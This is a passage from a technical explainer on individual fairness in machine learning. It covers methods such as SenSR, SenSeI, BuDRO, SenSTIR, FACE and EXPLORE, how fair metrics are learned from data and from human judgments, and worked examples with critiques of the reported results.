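SenSR reaches 65% for both even with a movement budget of zero, and no setting produces the rows in between. Yurochkin and Sun saw the same pattern in a toy dataset where points at the same height were comparable but the labels also depended on horizontal position. With SenSeI, the line between the two classes turned gradually towards the horizontal as they raised $\rho$, while with SenSR it was horizontal at every budget they tried, including zero. This is because sideways movement uses none of the budget in that dataset, and it can raise the loss a great deal for any line that isn't horizontal.

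Someone who wants complete equality between comparable people may not need intermediate values of $\rho$. These values matter more when the metric is doubtful, because a moderate $\rho$ limits the damage from enforcing a wrong metric. Yurochkin and Sun used $\rho=5$ in two experiments with text and $\rho=40$ on census data, so a value that suits one task may not suit another.

SenSeI doesn't repair the labels any better than SenSR does. The average probability over all 100 applicants stays at 65% in every row, because the penalty only moves probability from one group to the other.

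### Fair on average or fair to everyone

SenSeI's definition limits the average change in output for a single budget $\epsilon$ on average distance, whereas the condition of Dwork and colleagues covers every pair of people at every distance. Yurochkin and Sun changed the definition because a sample can't reveal violations that affect a vanishingly small part of the population, and because a limit on every pair is hard to enforce during training. A model that satisfies the original inequality with constant $L$ always has $R(h)\le L\epsilon$, since the average change in output can't exceed $L$ times the average distance, but a model that has $R(h)\le L\epsilon$ can still violate the original inequality for some pairs.

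Still, a low average does say something about individuals. Yurochkin and Sun prove that if a model is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-distributionally individually fair, then for any $\tau>0$

$$P\Big(\max_{x':\,d_x(X,x')\le\epsilon} d_y\big(h(X),h(x')\big)\ge\tau\Big)\le\frac{\delta}{\tau}$$

The left-hand side is the share of people whose worst change in output, among counterparts within distance $\epsilon$, is at least $\tau$. The proof uses Markov's inequality. If the share of people with a worst change of at least $\tau$ were more than $\delta/\tau$, they alone would push the average above $\delta$.

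Suppose $\delta=0.02$ and the outputs are interview probabilities. Then at most 10% of applicants have a close counterpart whose probability differs from theirs by 20 percentage points or more, and at most 4% have one with a difference of 50 points or more. For differences of 2 points or more, the bound is 100%, so it rules nothing out. Among 10,000 applicants, up to 1,000 could face the 20-point difference, and they need not be a random selection. If the model reacts to names only on nursing applications, and these make up 8% of the total, every nursing applicant could face a 25-point change and the average change across all applicants would still be 0.02.

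Limiting the average distance applicants move, as SenSeI does, is in one respect a stricter test of the model than limiting how far each applicant moves. Suppose $\epsilon=0.05$ and a model invites everyone above a certain merit threshold and rejects everyone below it. Half the applicants would have to move 0.1 to cross the threshold, and the rest are far from it. If each applicant may move only 0.05, no decision changes and the model looks perfectly fair. SenSeI's definition lets the first half move 0.1 while the others stay put, because the average is still 0.05, so $R(h)$ is at least 0.5.

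### When the model is made of decision trees

Gradient boosting is popular for data in tables, such as loan applications. It builds a model from many small decision trees, adding them one at a time so that each new tree corrects errors the earlier ones left. A decision tree sorts people by thresholds, such as whether their savings exceed a certain amount, and gives everyone in the same branch the same output. A small change to an input therefore usually changes nothing, and the output jumps at a threshold, so a gradient search has no slope to follow.

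In BuDRO, Vargo and colleagues keep SenSR's worst-case loss but restrict the search to inputs that occur in the training data. In the earlier example, SenSR's search constructed a counterpart with merit 0.11 and $s=-1$ for the invited applicant with merit 0.5 and $s=1$. BuDRO instead calculates what the loss would be if each of the other applicants' inputs carried the label "invite". Suppose one of them has merit 0.45 and $s=-1$. The example's model gives this person a 35% probability of an invitation, so the loss would be 1.04, at a squared distance of only 0.0025 from the invited applicant. If this is the worst case, the program fits the next tree as if an applicant with that input had been invited.

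Choosing the worst case for the whole dataset becomes a linear program. Let $C_{ij}$ be the squared fair distance between people $i$ and $j$, and let $R_{ij}$ be the loss if $j$'s label were attached to $i$'s input. The unknown $\Pi_{ij}$ is the weight that the program moves from $j$ to $i$:

$$\max_{\Pi\ge 0}\;\sum_{i,j}R_{ij}\Pi_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\Pi_{ij}\le\epsilon\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_i\Pi_{ij}=\frac{1}{n}\;\text{ for each } j$$

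The losses enter this problem as plain numbers, so the shape of the model doesn't matter. Standard solvers find the exact best answer, whereas a gradient search can stop at the wrong peak. The difficulty is size, because 10,000 examples give 100 million unknowns. Duality helps again: once the program has found the right price, each example simply goes to the training input with the highest loss minus price times distance. (Several people often tie, because the metric ignores the sensitive directions. The program then picks one at random, which gives up some of the exactness.)

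The restriction makes the search less able to find unfairness, as Vargo and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose every applicant with $s=-1$ in the data had a merit of −0.9 or less. With the penalty weight of 2 used earlier, the penalty for moving the invited applicant there would exceed the increase in loss. The program would therefore leave the input where it was and miss the model's bias against equally able people with $s=-1$. The gap between the restricted search and the full one shrinks with the number of examples $n$ only at the rate $n^{-1/(2d)}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions the search effectively has to cover. With $d=5$, halving the error takes about a thousand times as much data. Because its search is restricted to training inputs, BuDRO also gives no protection against adversarial attacks, which rely on inputs from outside the training set.

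Vargo and colleagues tested the method on three standard datasets. German Credit labels 1,000 people as good or bad credit risks, Adult records whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and COMPAS records whether a criminal defendant reoffended within two years. Their main measure was *prediction consistency*, the share of test inputs whose predicted class stays the same under every swap tested. The table gives averages over ten random splits of the data. Accuracy for German Credit and Adult is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on each class.

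| Dataset | Accuracy, plain → BuDRO | Attribute swapped | Consistency, plain → BuDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 72.3% → 71.5% | gender and marital status | 92.0% → 97.4% |
| Adult | 84.4% → 81.5% | marital status | 94.2% → 94.4% |
| Adult | 84.4% → 81.5% | gender and race | 91.3% → 95.7% |
| COMPAS | 67.7% → 65.2% | gender | 94.4% → 100% |
| COMPAS | 67.7% → 65.2% | race | 98.1% → 100% |

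The perfect scores on COMPAS are the least surprising, since the swaps changed the same attributes that Vargo and colleagues had used to build the metric. German Credit is a harder test because they built the metric from age but swapped gender and marital status, so the gain had to carry over to attributes the metric didn't target. The gain amounts to about 11 people in a test set of 200. On Adult, consistency under changes of marital status hardly improved, because plain boosting already did well on it.

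They also tried removing the sensitive directions from the data before training. On Adult, this guaranteed 100% consistency for gender and race, but consistency for marital status fell to 88.1%, well below that of plain boosting. A model that can't use gender directly can rely more on features correlated with it, such as being a husband or a wife.

On Adult, BuDRO was more accurate than a neural network trained with SenSR (81.5% against 78.9%), but SenSR was more consistent for gender and race, at 98.4%. Part of BuDRO's lead in accuracy probably comes from its use of trees, since plain boosting was also more accurate than a plain neural network on Adult. On COMPAS, the two fair methods were equally accurate and BuDRO was slightly more consistent.

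### When the model ranks people

A recruiter who searches a database of candidates may never see the people ranked at the bottom. *Individually Fair Ranking* (Bower, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2021) adapts SenSeI to ranking and calls the result SenSTIR. The model's input is now a whole set of candidates, so a comparable pair consists of two sets, such as the original candidates and the same candidates with every gender flipped. A fair model should rank both sets the same way.

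This calls for a distance between sets. Bower and colleagues use a Wasserstein distance, which for two sets of $n$ candidates comes to

$$d_Q(q,q')=\min_{\sigma}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}d_x\big(x_j,\,x'_{\sigma(j)}\big)$$

where $\sigma$ runs over all ways of matching the candidates in one set one-to-one with those in the other. Suppose the metric counts only merit. If one set has merits of 5, 3 and 1 and the other has 1.3, 5 and 3, the best matching pairs 5 with 5, 3 with 3 and 1 with 1.3, and the distance is 0.1.

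SenSTIR trains a ranking model that scores each candidate and then draws a random order in which higher scores tend to come first. It searches for the comparable set of candidates on which the scores change most, and the penalty is half the sum of the squared changes. The budget, the multiplier that enforces it and the weight $\rho$ work as in SenSeI. Training maximises NDCG instead of minimising an ordinary loss. NDCG is a standard measure of ranking quality that is higher when the relevant candidates are near the top and equals 1 for the best possible order.

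Taken literally, the distance ignores the order in which the candidates are listed, but the penalty compares their scores position by position. Reordering the same candidates therefore adds no distance but changes the scores at each position, even if the model is perfectly fair. The search probably rarely reorders candidates this way, because it starts from the original list and moves each candidate in small steps.

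Bower and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data. Each item had two features that together determined its relevance, but for minority items the second feature was always recorded as 0. A plain model used both features and gave minority items scores that were far too low. As $\rho$ rose, SenSTIR's model gradually stopped using the corrupted feature and gave nearly equal scores to minority and majority items with nearly the same relevance. It also lost useful information, because the second feature was accurate for majority items.

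To test SenSTIR on data about real people, the researchers drew sets of ten from German Credit and trained models to rank the creditworthy people first. They built the metric from age but tested the models by flipping everyone's gender and comparing the rankings before and after with Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 when the order is identical, and swapping two neighbours in a list of ten lowers it to about 0.96. SenSTIR reached 1 while keeping a relatively high NDCG. Removing the age-related directions from the data before training did worse than plain training, as it had for marital status on Adult.

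Bower and colleagues also compared SenSTIR with Fair-PG-Rank, which trains for a group measure of whether each group gets prominence in proportion to its relevance. At the same ranking quality, SenSTIR typically did better even on that measure. On a Microsoft dataset of web searches, strong settings of Fair-PG-Rank produced rankings worse than random, while SenSTIR lost quality gradually. This dataset contains no people, so they treated low-quality web pages as the disadvantaged group.

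They conclude that individual fairness is enough for group fairness, but that group fairness is not enough for individual fairness. This conclusion is too general to draw from one real dataset of 1,000 people with a simulated ranking task and another dataset with an artificial fairness problem. Whether individual fairness leads to group fairness also depends on how far apart the metric places the groups, as Dwork and colleagues had already shown.

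### Where the methods stand today

In their survey of exact and approximate methods, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) explain that enforcing individual fairness directly on every pair is generally intractable, and they present SenSR and SenSeI as two of several workable substitutes. Another, LCIFR (2020), learns a representation of the data in which comparable people lie close together, so that existing robustness-checking tools can certify the model's fairness. CertiFair runs two copies of a network side by side and trains against a calculated bound on how much their outputs can differ. Work from 2024 connects the Wasserstein approach with models of cause and effect.

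A newer method also uses a form of SenSR's basic step. According to Vidal and Ferry's survey, Mohammadi and colleagues (2023) look for counterparts that differ only in their sensitive attributes, and add the worst ones to the training data with the original label. They find these counterparts with an exact solver instead of a gradient search. The survey's chapter on fairness does not mention the boosting and ranking versions.

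The survey's formula for SenSeI also differs from the original. It requires both members of each pair to follow the observed population, while Yurochkin and Sun require this of only one. With 80 men and 20 women, the survey's version can pair at most 20 men with women and 20 women with men. If the model gives men 75% and women 25%, the measured unfairness is 0.2 instead of 0.5. Anyone who implements the survey's formula would underestimate unfairness most when one group is small.

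The table sets the four methods beside counterfactual logit pairing, which works from a fixed swap list.

| Method | What it searches over | What it penalises | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual logit pairing | nothing; it picks a random swap from the list | the change in raw scores | a swap list |
| SenSR | any input, with the original label | the loss on the worst-case comparable input | a fair metric, labels, a model with input gradients |
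| SenSeI | any input, without using the label | the largest change in output, times $\rho$ | a fair metric, a model with input gradients, a choice of $\rho$ |
| BuDRO (gradient boosting) | inputs of other people in the training data, with the original label | the loss on the worst-case reassignment | a fair metric, labels, training data that contains comparable people |
| SenSTIR (ranking) | any set of candidates of the same size | the largest change in the candidates' scores, times $\rho$ | a fair metric for single candidates, relevance scores, a model with input gradients, a choice of $\rho$ |

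## How can the fair metric be learned from data?

SenSR, SenSeI and similar methods need a fair metric before training can start. In most experiments so far, this means choosing the matrix $\Sigma$. For a table with a gender column, a person could write a rough $\Sigma$ by hand. That isn't feasible for word embeddings of 300 numbers, none of which represents gender, so researchers estimate the matrix from examples.

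### Ignoring whatever predicts the attribute

On the Adult census data, Yurochkin and colleagues used the gender column to find other features that stand in for it. They set the column to zero and fitted a logistic regression that predicts gender from everything else. The regression gives each feature a weight, and the list of weights $w$ is also a direction in feature space, the one along which the predicted gender changes fastest. Their sensitive subspace consists of $w$, the gender column and the race column. The metric is

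$$\Sigma = I - P$$

where $P$ projects onto these directions. It ignores them completely and counts every other direction in full. A metric that ignored only the gender column would still charge the search for changing "husband" to "wife", whereas $w$ can make part of that change free.

For a sensitive attribute with more than two values, the method fits one list of weights per value, and the metric ignores differences along all of them. The method needs the sensitive attribute only for a small subset of people and only to build the metric, which helps when privacy rules restrict who may see the attribute.

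However, the direction that best predicts an attribute may not be the direction in which the groups differ. Suppose applicants take two tests. Within each gender, both scores have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. Men average one point more on the first test and the same on the second, so the group averages differ by $(1, 0)$. The best linear predictor of gender has weights proportional to $(1, -0.8)$, because subtracting the second score cancels out the ability that both tests measure. A metric that ignores the direction $(1, -0.8)$ still puts the average woman and the average man 0.62 apart, so it penalizes the search for a move that should count as zero distance. Gender also stays partly predictable. With normally distributed scores and equal numbers of men and women, a linear classifier is right 80% of the time using the original scores and 59% of the time after this direction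 is removed.

To remove the leftover, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, fit a classifier, remove its direction, fit a new classifier to what remains, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than guessing. In the example this takes two rounds. Since there are only two features, this would remove everything the tests measured.

### FACE: groups that differ in nothing relevant

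Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, proposed two methods that can do without a record of the sensitive attribute. FACE (Factor Analysis of Comparable Embeddings) starts from groups of examples that someone considers comparable. It assumes that the embedding $\varphi$ of each example is a sum:

$$\varphi = A u + B v + \text{noise}$$

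Here $u$ holds the person's sensitive attributes and $v$ the relevant ones, and the matrices $A$ and $B$ turn them into an embedding. Nobody observes $u$ or $v$. But if everyone in a group has the same $v$, subtracting the group's average cancels $Bv$, and any variation that is left comes from the sensitive attributes or from noise. The procedure is short:

1. Subtract each group's average from its members.
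2. Pool the results and find the $k$ directions along which they vary most.
3. Project those directions out, which gives $\Sigma = I - QQ^\top$, where the columns of $Q$ are the $k$ directions.

The groups can be as small as pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "king" and "queen". "He" and "king" differ in much more than gender, but they belong to separate pairs, so centring each pair removes this difference.

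Take one group of four comparable examples with two features: $(3, 0.1)$, $(-3, -0.1)$, $(2, 0)$ and $(-2, 0)$. Their average is already zero. The squares of the first feature add up to 26, those of the second to 0.02, and the products of the two features to 0.6. The main direction of variation makes an angle $\theta$ with the first axis, where

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2 \times 0.6}{26 - 0.02}$$

so $\theta \approx 0.023$ and the direction is about $(1, 0.023)$. Projecting it out gives

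$$\Sigma \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.00053 & -0.023 \\ -0.023 & 0.9995 \end{pmatrix}$$

From four examples, FACE has learned a metric that gives the first feature almost no weight. Points six units apart along the first axis now have a squared distance of $36 \times 0.00053 \approx 0.019$, or a distance of about 0.14, while points one unit apart along the second axis are still about 1 apart.

The slight tilt matters if the search makes long moves. The free direction is $(1, 0.023)$, so moving 43 units along the first feature lets the search change the second by about one unit, at zero distance under the fair metric. If the first two examples had been $(3, 1)$ and $(-3, -1)$, the direction would have been about $(1, 0.24)$, and the same change in the second feature would have taken a little over four units.

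Mukherjee and colleagues bound the size of this error. For $n$ comparable pairs in $d$ dimensions, with high probability,

$$\|\hat\Sigma - \Sigma_0\| \;\le\; b + \frac{\max(\delta, \delta^2)}{\gamma - \max(\delta, \delta^2)}$$

$$b = \left(\frac{\text{variance along the weakest sensitive direction}}{\text{largest variance from everything else}} - 1\right)^{-1}, \qquad \delta = \frac{C\sqrt{d} + t}{\sqrt{n}}$$

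The left-hand side compares the estimated metric with the ideal one. It is 0 if FACE ignores exactly the right directions and 1 if at least one of them is completely wrong. The number $\gamma$ is the gap between the smallest sensitive variance and the largest relevant one, and $C$ is a constant. A larger $t$ makes the bound looser but more likely to hold.

The second term is ordinary estimation error, or variance. It shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes about four times as many pairs. The bias $b$ stays the same however many pairs there are, because it comes from relevant differences inside the supposedly comparable pairs. If the sensitive variation is 11 times as large as everything else, $b$ is 0.1. If it is only twice as large, $b$ is 1 and the bound says nothing. (The formula is pessimistic about noise. Noise of equal size in every direction raises $b$ but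 wouldn't actually tilt the result.)

The theorem doesn't apply when the relevant variation is larger than the irrelevant variation, and FACE can then do harm. For example, if a group of nurses varies more in experience than in anything connected with gender, the main direction will be experience. The resulting metric will then let the search change a veteran into a beginner without adding any distance.

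### EXPLORE: pairs marked comparable or not

The other method, EXPLORE (Embedded Xenial Pairs Logistic Regression), also learns from pairs that are *not* comparable. Each pair has a label $y$, which is 1 if a person considers the two examples comparable and 0 otherwise. The model of these answers is

$$P(y = 1) = \frac{2}{1 + e^{d}}, \qquad d = (\varphi_1 - \varphi_2)^\top \Sigma\, (\varphi_1 - \varphi_2)$$

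At distance $d = 0$ the person is certain to call the pair comparable. The probability is 54% at $d = 1$ and 9% at $d = 3$. EXPLORE looks for the matrix that makes the actual answers most likely, which means maximising

$$\ell(\Sigma) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \left[\, y_i \log\frac{2}{1+e^{d_i}} + (1-y_i)\log\left(1 - \frac{2}{1+e^{d_i}}\right)\right]$$

It does this by gradient steps on random batches of pairs, with step size $\eta$:

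$$\Sigma \leftarrow \Pi\big(\Sigma + \eta\, \nabla \ell(\Sigma)\big)$$

The operation $\Pi$ replaces any negative eigenvalue of the matrix with zero, since a negative eigenvalue would produce negative squared distances. The function $\ell$ is concave, so the program cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the global one, as SenSR's search can.

Suppose $\Sigma$ starts as the identity matrix and the data contain two pairs, a comparable pair that differs by 1 in the first feature and an incomparable pair that differs by 1 in the second. With a step size of 1, the first update lowers the weight on the first feature from 1 to 0.63 and raises the weight on the second from 1 to 1.43. At the fourth update the first weight would become negative, so $\Pi$ sets it to zero and that feature no longer affects the metric. The second weight would keep growing, because no comparable pair differs in the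 second feature.

FACE either ignores a direction or counts it in full, while EXPLORE can give it any weight and doesn't require choosing how many directions to ignore. Mukherjee and colleagues describe the choice between them as a trade-off between bias and variance. A large group of comparable examples contains more information than separate pairs, and FACE uses all of it. But if the group also varies in relevant ways, FACE's estimate is biased, and EXPLORE is safer. They therefore recommend FACE when people can easily agree on a group, as with first names, and EXPLORE when they can't.

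### Word associations before and after

Mukherjee and colleagues compared the methods using the Word Embedding Association Test. It measures whether one set of words, such as European-American first names, lies closer to pleasant words relative to unpleasant ones than another set does, such as African-American first names. The effect size is the difference in this relative closeness between the two sets, divided by its spread across all the words in them. The p-value is the share of random regroupings of these words that produce a bigger difference.

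For FACE, they treated 1,200 popular baby names from New York City as one comparable group and ignored 3, 10 or 50 directions. For EXPLORE, they drew 50,000 pairs of names as comparable examples and 50,000 pairs of a positive and a negative word as incomparable examples. The table shows effect sizes for the seven associations they considered unfair. An asterisk marks associations that were no longer statistically significant at the 0.05 level.

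| Association tested | Plain embeddings | EXPLORE | FACE, 3 directions | FACE, 10 | FACE, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race of names and pleasantness, first list | 1.36 | 0.62 | 0.17* | 0.46* | 0.33* |
| The same, second list | 1.49 | 0.49* | 0.15* | 0.67* | 0.51* |
| The same, third list | 1.31 | 0.55* | 0.31* | 0.30* | 0.34* |
| Male or female names and career or family | 1.69 | 0.25* | 1.24 | 1.13 | 0.53* |
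| Maths or arts and male or female terms | 1.50 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.18 | 1.16 |
| Science or arts and male or female terms | 1.05 | 0.65* | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.30* |
| Young or old people's names and pleasantness | 1.00 | 0.60* | 0.50* | 1.27 | 1.16 |

EXPLORE and FACE with 50 directions each reduced five of the seven associations to the point where the test no longer detected them. Those five may not be entirely gone, because some of the word lists are short and an effect of 0.65 is not negligible. All the versions kept three harmless associations, such as flowers being more pleasant than insects. Two older methods for cleaning word embeddings removed none of the seven.

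None of the new metrics removed the link between maths or arts and male or female terms. One of the older methods did better, reducing the effect to 0.84. That method builds its gender direction from pairs such as "he" and "she", while the new metrics were learned only from names. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest adding gendered terms to the comparable examples but didn't test this.

### Sensitive information outside the ignored directions

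FACE's error bound assumes that the number of sensitive directions, $k$, is known in advance. In practice someone has to guess it, and the table shows that the effect of the guess is hard to predict. With 3 directions, FACE removed the age association but not the one between gender and careers. With 50, it removed the gender association but left the age association stronger than in the plain embeddings. Ignoring more directions isn't a safe default either, because ignoring all 300 would make every word comparable to every other.

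For gender, the right number of directions may be large. Ravfogel and colleagues found that the gender information in word embeddings spans "dozens to hundreds" of directions. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) had already shown in *Lipstick on a Pig* that removing a single direction helps little. They took embeddings with the main gender direction removed and sorted 1,000 words with strong gender associations into two clusters by position alone. The clusters matched the words' original gender associations 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the removal. "Nurse" was no longer close to openly feminine words, but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Maths and arts words also kept their links to male and female names, respectively.

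Even removing many directions leaves information that a nonlinear classifier can use. After 35 rounds of the method in *Null It Out*, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. Ravfogel and colleagues expected this, since their method guarantees protection only against linear classifiers.

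For example, suppose one group has members at $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ and the other has members at $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. Both groups have the same average, so a linear classifier finds no useful direction, and a metric built from its weights ignores no direction. Yet the groups are easy to tell apart, because the two coordinates have the same sign in one group and opposite signs in the other. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a similar example for LEACE, a method that makes the groups' averages equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible.

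Nonlinear methods can remove more information about the attribute, but useful information can be lost too. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) track how much useful information disappears as the attribute becomes harder to recover. The loss was smaller with embeddings from more capable models, which keep different kinds of information better separated. In the method of *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), the user again chooses how many dimensions to keep, and the attribute gets steadily harder to recover as that number falls. According to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), earlier linear methods come with proofs but remove the attribute incompletely, while earlier nonlinear methods remove more but have few guarantees. The paper offers a nonlinear method with guarantees that hold under stated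 conditions on the population.

These studies all delete information from the data, and SenSR doesn't, so their results are only indirect evidence about fair metrics. If a network can recover gender from an embedding, the information is there, but a hiring model might not use it. Still, the moves SenSR allows without penalty all follow straight lines. If real counterparts differ along a curve, the search is penalized for reaching them. Mukherjee and colleagues justify straight lines by noting that embeddings learned by neural networks tend to flatten curved structure. The 85.0% result suggests that, for gender in word embeddings, this flattening is far from complete.

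### When the relevant and the sensitive overlap

A projection can remove sensitive information without also removing relevant information only if the two lie in different directions. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) study cases where they don't. In their medical example, a hospital shares embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but wants to hide whether a patient has a chest tube, which is strongly associated with a collapsed lung. They prove that in such cases no change to the embeddings can keep a linear signal for the diagnosis while hiding the tube from linear classifiers both among all patients and among patients with the same diagnosis. When they applied LEACE to 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, the sensitive attribute remained detectable among people with the same task label for all four image models they tried.

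The Adult dataset has the same problem on a smaller scale. There, 31% of men and 11% of women earn at least $50,000. By He and colleagues' formula, someone who knew only the income labels could rank a random man above a random woman 60% of the time, counting ties as half. A regression that predicts gender will therefore tend to use features that also predict income, such as working hours. Once the metric ignores differences along the regression's weights, the search can change part of a real difference in working hours without adding to the distance.

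One way around this is to look for gender differences only among people with the same label. When Ravfogel and colleagues classified people by profession, they fitted each gender classifier to members of a single profession. Mukherjee and colleagues did something similar when they used EXPLORE on the Adult dataset. They compared people using labels rather than human judgments, calling two people comparable if they had the same income label and opposite gender, and incomparable if their income labels differed.

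This rule relies entirely on the labels, even if they are biased. In the earlier example of the biased recruiter, all 1,600 pairs of a man and a woman were comparable. The rule would mark 1,000 of them as incomparable, and in 900 of these only the man was invited. On Adult, it marks 35% of all pairs of a man and a woman as incomparable, and the man has the higher income in 78% of these. Some of those income gaps reflect differences in work. If others reflect unequal pay for the same work, the metric is still learned as if those two people were not comparable.

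Mukherjee and colleagues reduced this problem by also removing the gender-predicting direction from the finished metric, so the labels can't make that direction count. They did nothing equivalent for race, although 26% of white people in the data and 15% of the others earn at least $50,000. A feature that tracks race can therefore count as relevant if it helps to separate the income classes. SenSR's balanced accuracy was slightly higher with this metric than with the original (79.4% against 78.9%), but that doesn't show that the metric avoids this problem, because balanced accuracy depends on the same labels.

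### Asking which of two people is closer

The alternative is to ask people, and newer work tries to make the questions easier. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, learn a metric from questions of the form "is person $i$ more similar to person $j$ or to person $k$?" Their model allows for mistakes. The probability that the expert picks $j$ is

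$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\,d^2(x_i, x_j) - d^2(x_i, x_k)}}$$

The expert picks $j$ 73% of the time if the squared distance to $j$ is smaller by 1, and 95% of the time if it is smaller by 3. Fitting the matrix to the answers is harder than in EXPLORE, because the matrix must have low rank, and gradient descent from a poor starting point is not guaranteed to succeed. The program therefore first uses the answers to roughly estimate all the distances, and starts the descent from that estimate. The error then provably shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, down to a remainder proportional to $1/n$ for $n$ people.

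The low rank is a strong assumption. In the experiments, the true metric had rank 3 and the artificial datasets had 20 features. Such a metric ignores 17 of the 20 directions, whereas FACE ignores only a few. The low-rank metric also doesn't treat sensitive features separately, so gender would still count if the experts let it influence their answers.

Olson and colleagues trained networks with SenSeI on the learned metric and checked them against the true one. They measured the average ratio of the loss at the worst comparable input the search found to the loss at the original input. The ratios under the two metrics differed by less than 1% on all five datasets, two artificial and three real. But all ten ratios were within 1% of 1, and half were slightly below 1, although a search that works properly shouldn't end at a lower loss than it started with. The search apparently found almost nothing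 under either metric, so the close match is weak evidence that the learned metric would detect an unfair model.

The experiments also used far more answers than any panel of experts could give. With 120 people there are about 1.7 million possible questions, and the program received answers to half of them. A computer generated every answer from a randomly drawn metric, using the same formula that the method assumes.

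## Can people supply the judgments of who is comparable?

Olson and colleagues used a computer in place of experts in their experiments, but in practice people have to decide who is comparable. Dwork and colleagues hoped that regulators or civil rights organisations would do this, and noted that lenders and universities already use rough metrics, such as credit scores. One of their examples was AALIM, a cardiology project that looks for past patients similar to a new one so that a doctor can see what other physicians concluded, but it did not provide the kind of distance they needed. Because most tasks have no accepted metric, several researchers have turned to individuals instead of institutions.

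### Comparisons instead of distances

*Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) relies on a "human fairness arbiter", a fair-minded person who knows the field and can tell who is similar to whom but can't write down a formula for it. The arbiter judges how far apart two people are on a scale from 0 to 1, and whether one person is closer to a second or to a third.

Ilvento treats numerical distances between people as hard to obtain, because few people are used to judging them and each answer has to be consistent with the others. She expects comparisons to be much easier, since computer vision researchers have used them successfully, and her method needs only a few numerical distances.

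Ilvento's method relies on the fact that individual fairness is only at risk when a metric overestimates a distance. Suppose the true distance between two applicants is 0.3. If the metric puts them 0.5 apart, the model may treat them too differently. If it puts them 0.1 apart, the model must treat them more alike than fairness requires, which may reduce accuracy but isn't unfair to either applicant. Ilvento therefore looks for a *submetric*, which never exceeds the true distance $D$ by more than a small error $\alpha$.

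Distances from a single reference person $r$ are enough to make one:

$$D_r(x, y) = |D(r, x) - D(r, y)| \le D(x, y)$$

If one applicant is 0.2 from $r$ and another is 0.7 from $r$, the two must be at least 0.5 apart. The program finds the distances from $r$ like this:

1. It uses the arbiter's comparisons to sort everyone by their distance from $r$.
2. It asks for the actual distances of the first and last person in the list.
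3. If these differ by more than $\alpha$, it cuts the list in half and repeats step 2 for each half. Otherwise, it gives everyone in that part of the list the first person's distance.

Suppose there are 1,024 applicants, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and $\alpha = 0.1$. Four rounds of halving divide the list into 16 parts, and the arbiter gives 32 numbers instead of 1,024. But sorting the list takes about 9,000 comparisons, which is 25 hours of work at ten seconds each.

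Using only one reference person can also make the estimated distance far too low. Two applicants who are both 0.4 from $r$ get a distance of 0, although they could be as much as 0.8 apart. To reduce this error, one can use several reference people and take the largest of the resulting distances, which still can't be an overestimate. By Ilvento's formula, about 155 randomly chosen reference people will usually cover everyone who has at least 4% of the population close by. In the example, that would take about 1.4 million comparisons. Ilvento says her guarantees are conservative and that choosing reference people more carefully may be more efficient.

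To extend the metric to new applicants, the program learns yes-or-no rules such as "within 0.3 of this reference person". Ilvento has to assume that such rules are learnable. The resulting distance changes only in jumps, so the penalty would have no slope for SenSR's gradient search to follow. This distance would suit BuDRO better.

### Twenty jurors and 200 defendants

*An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data with Human Supervision* (Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2019) collected people's judgments about defendants. The COMPAS tool predicts the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and judges across the United States use it in bail decisions. The researchers recruited 29 Americans who said they had served on a jury, and kept the 20 who passed the attention checks and took at least 45 minutes. Each participant saw the demographic details and criminal histories of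 the same 200 defendants. For each defendant, they rated the likelihood of another crime within two years on a five-point scale, said whether they would grant bail, and rated their confidence in that decision.

None of these questions is about who is comparable. Wang and colleagues assumed that two defendants with the same risk rating are comparable. They knew of evidence that people find comparisons easier than ratings, but pointed out that past ratings and decisions are often already on file.

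They then tried three existing methods that, like EXPLORE, fit a matrix to the data:

- LMNN moves defendants with the same rating closer together and keeps those with other ratings out of the neighbourhood.
- MMC spreads out pairs with different ratings while keeping pairs with the same rating close.
- LSML turns the ratings into comparisons, so that a defendant rated 2 should be closer to one rated 3 than to one rated 5.

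They compared these with ordinary Euclidean distance and with a standard distance that corrects for correlated features. They trained each metric on 140 defendants and tested it on the other 60, over ten random splits.

The learned metrics did only slightly better than the two simple distances at predicting a defendant's rating from the five nearest neighbours, but significantly better at reproducing comparisons. Wang and colleagues also fitted LSML to the COMPAS tool's own risk scores. The best learned metric then got 38% of comparisons wrong, against 40% for Euclidean distance and about 50% for guessing. Across their tests, the gain on comparisons was 2 to 5 percentage points, about the same as the variation between random splits, though Wang and colleagues describe it as large.

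A bigger doubt is whether the ratings reflect the jurors' views of fairness at all. The jurors earned an extra $0.10 for each bail decision that matched what the defendant later did, and lost the same amount for each one that didn't. This gave them a financial reason to predict accurately, whether or not their decisions were fair. If they believed that men reoffend more often, a metric fitted to their ratings would count sex as a relevant difference, and SenSR's search would treat a change of sex as adding distance between two people when it should add none.

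### Flagging unfair pairs

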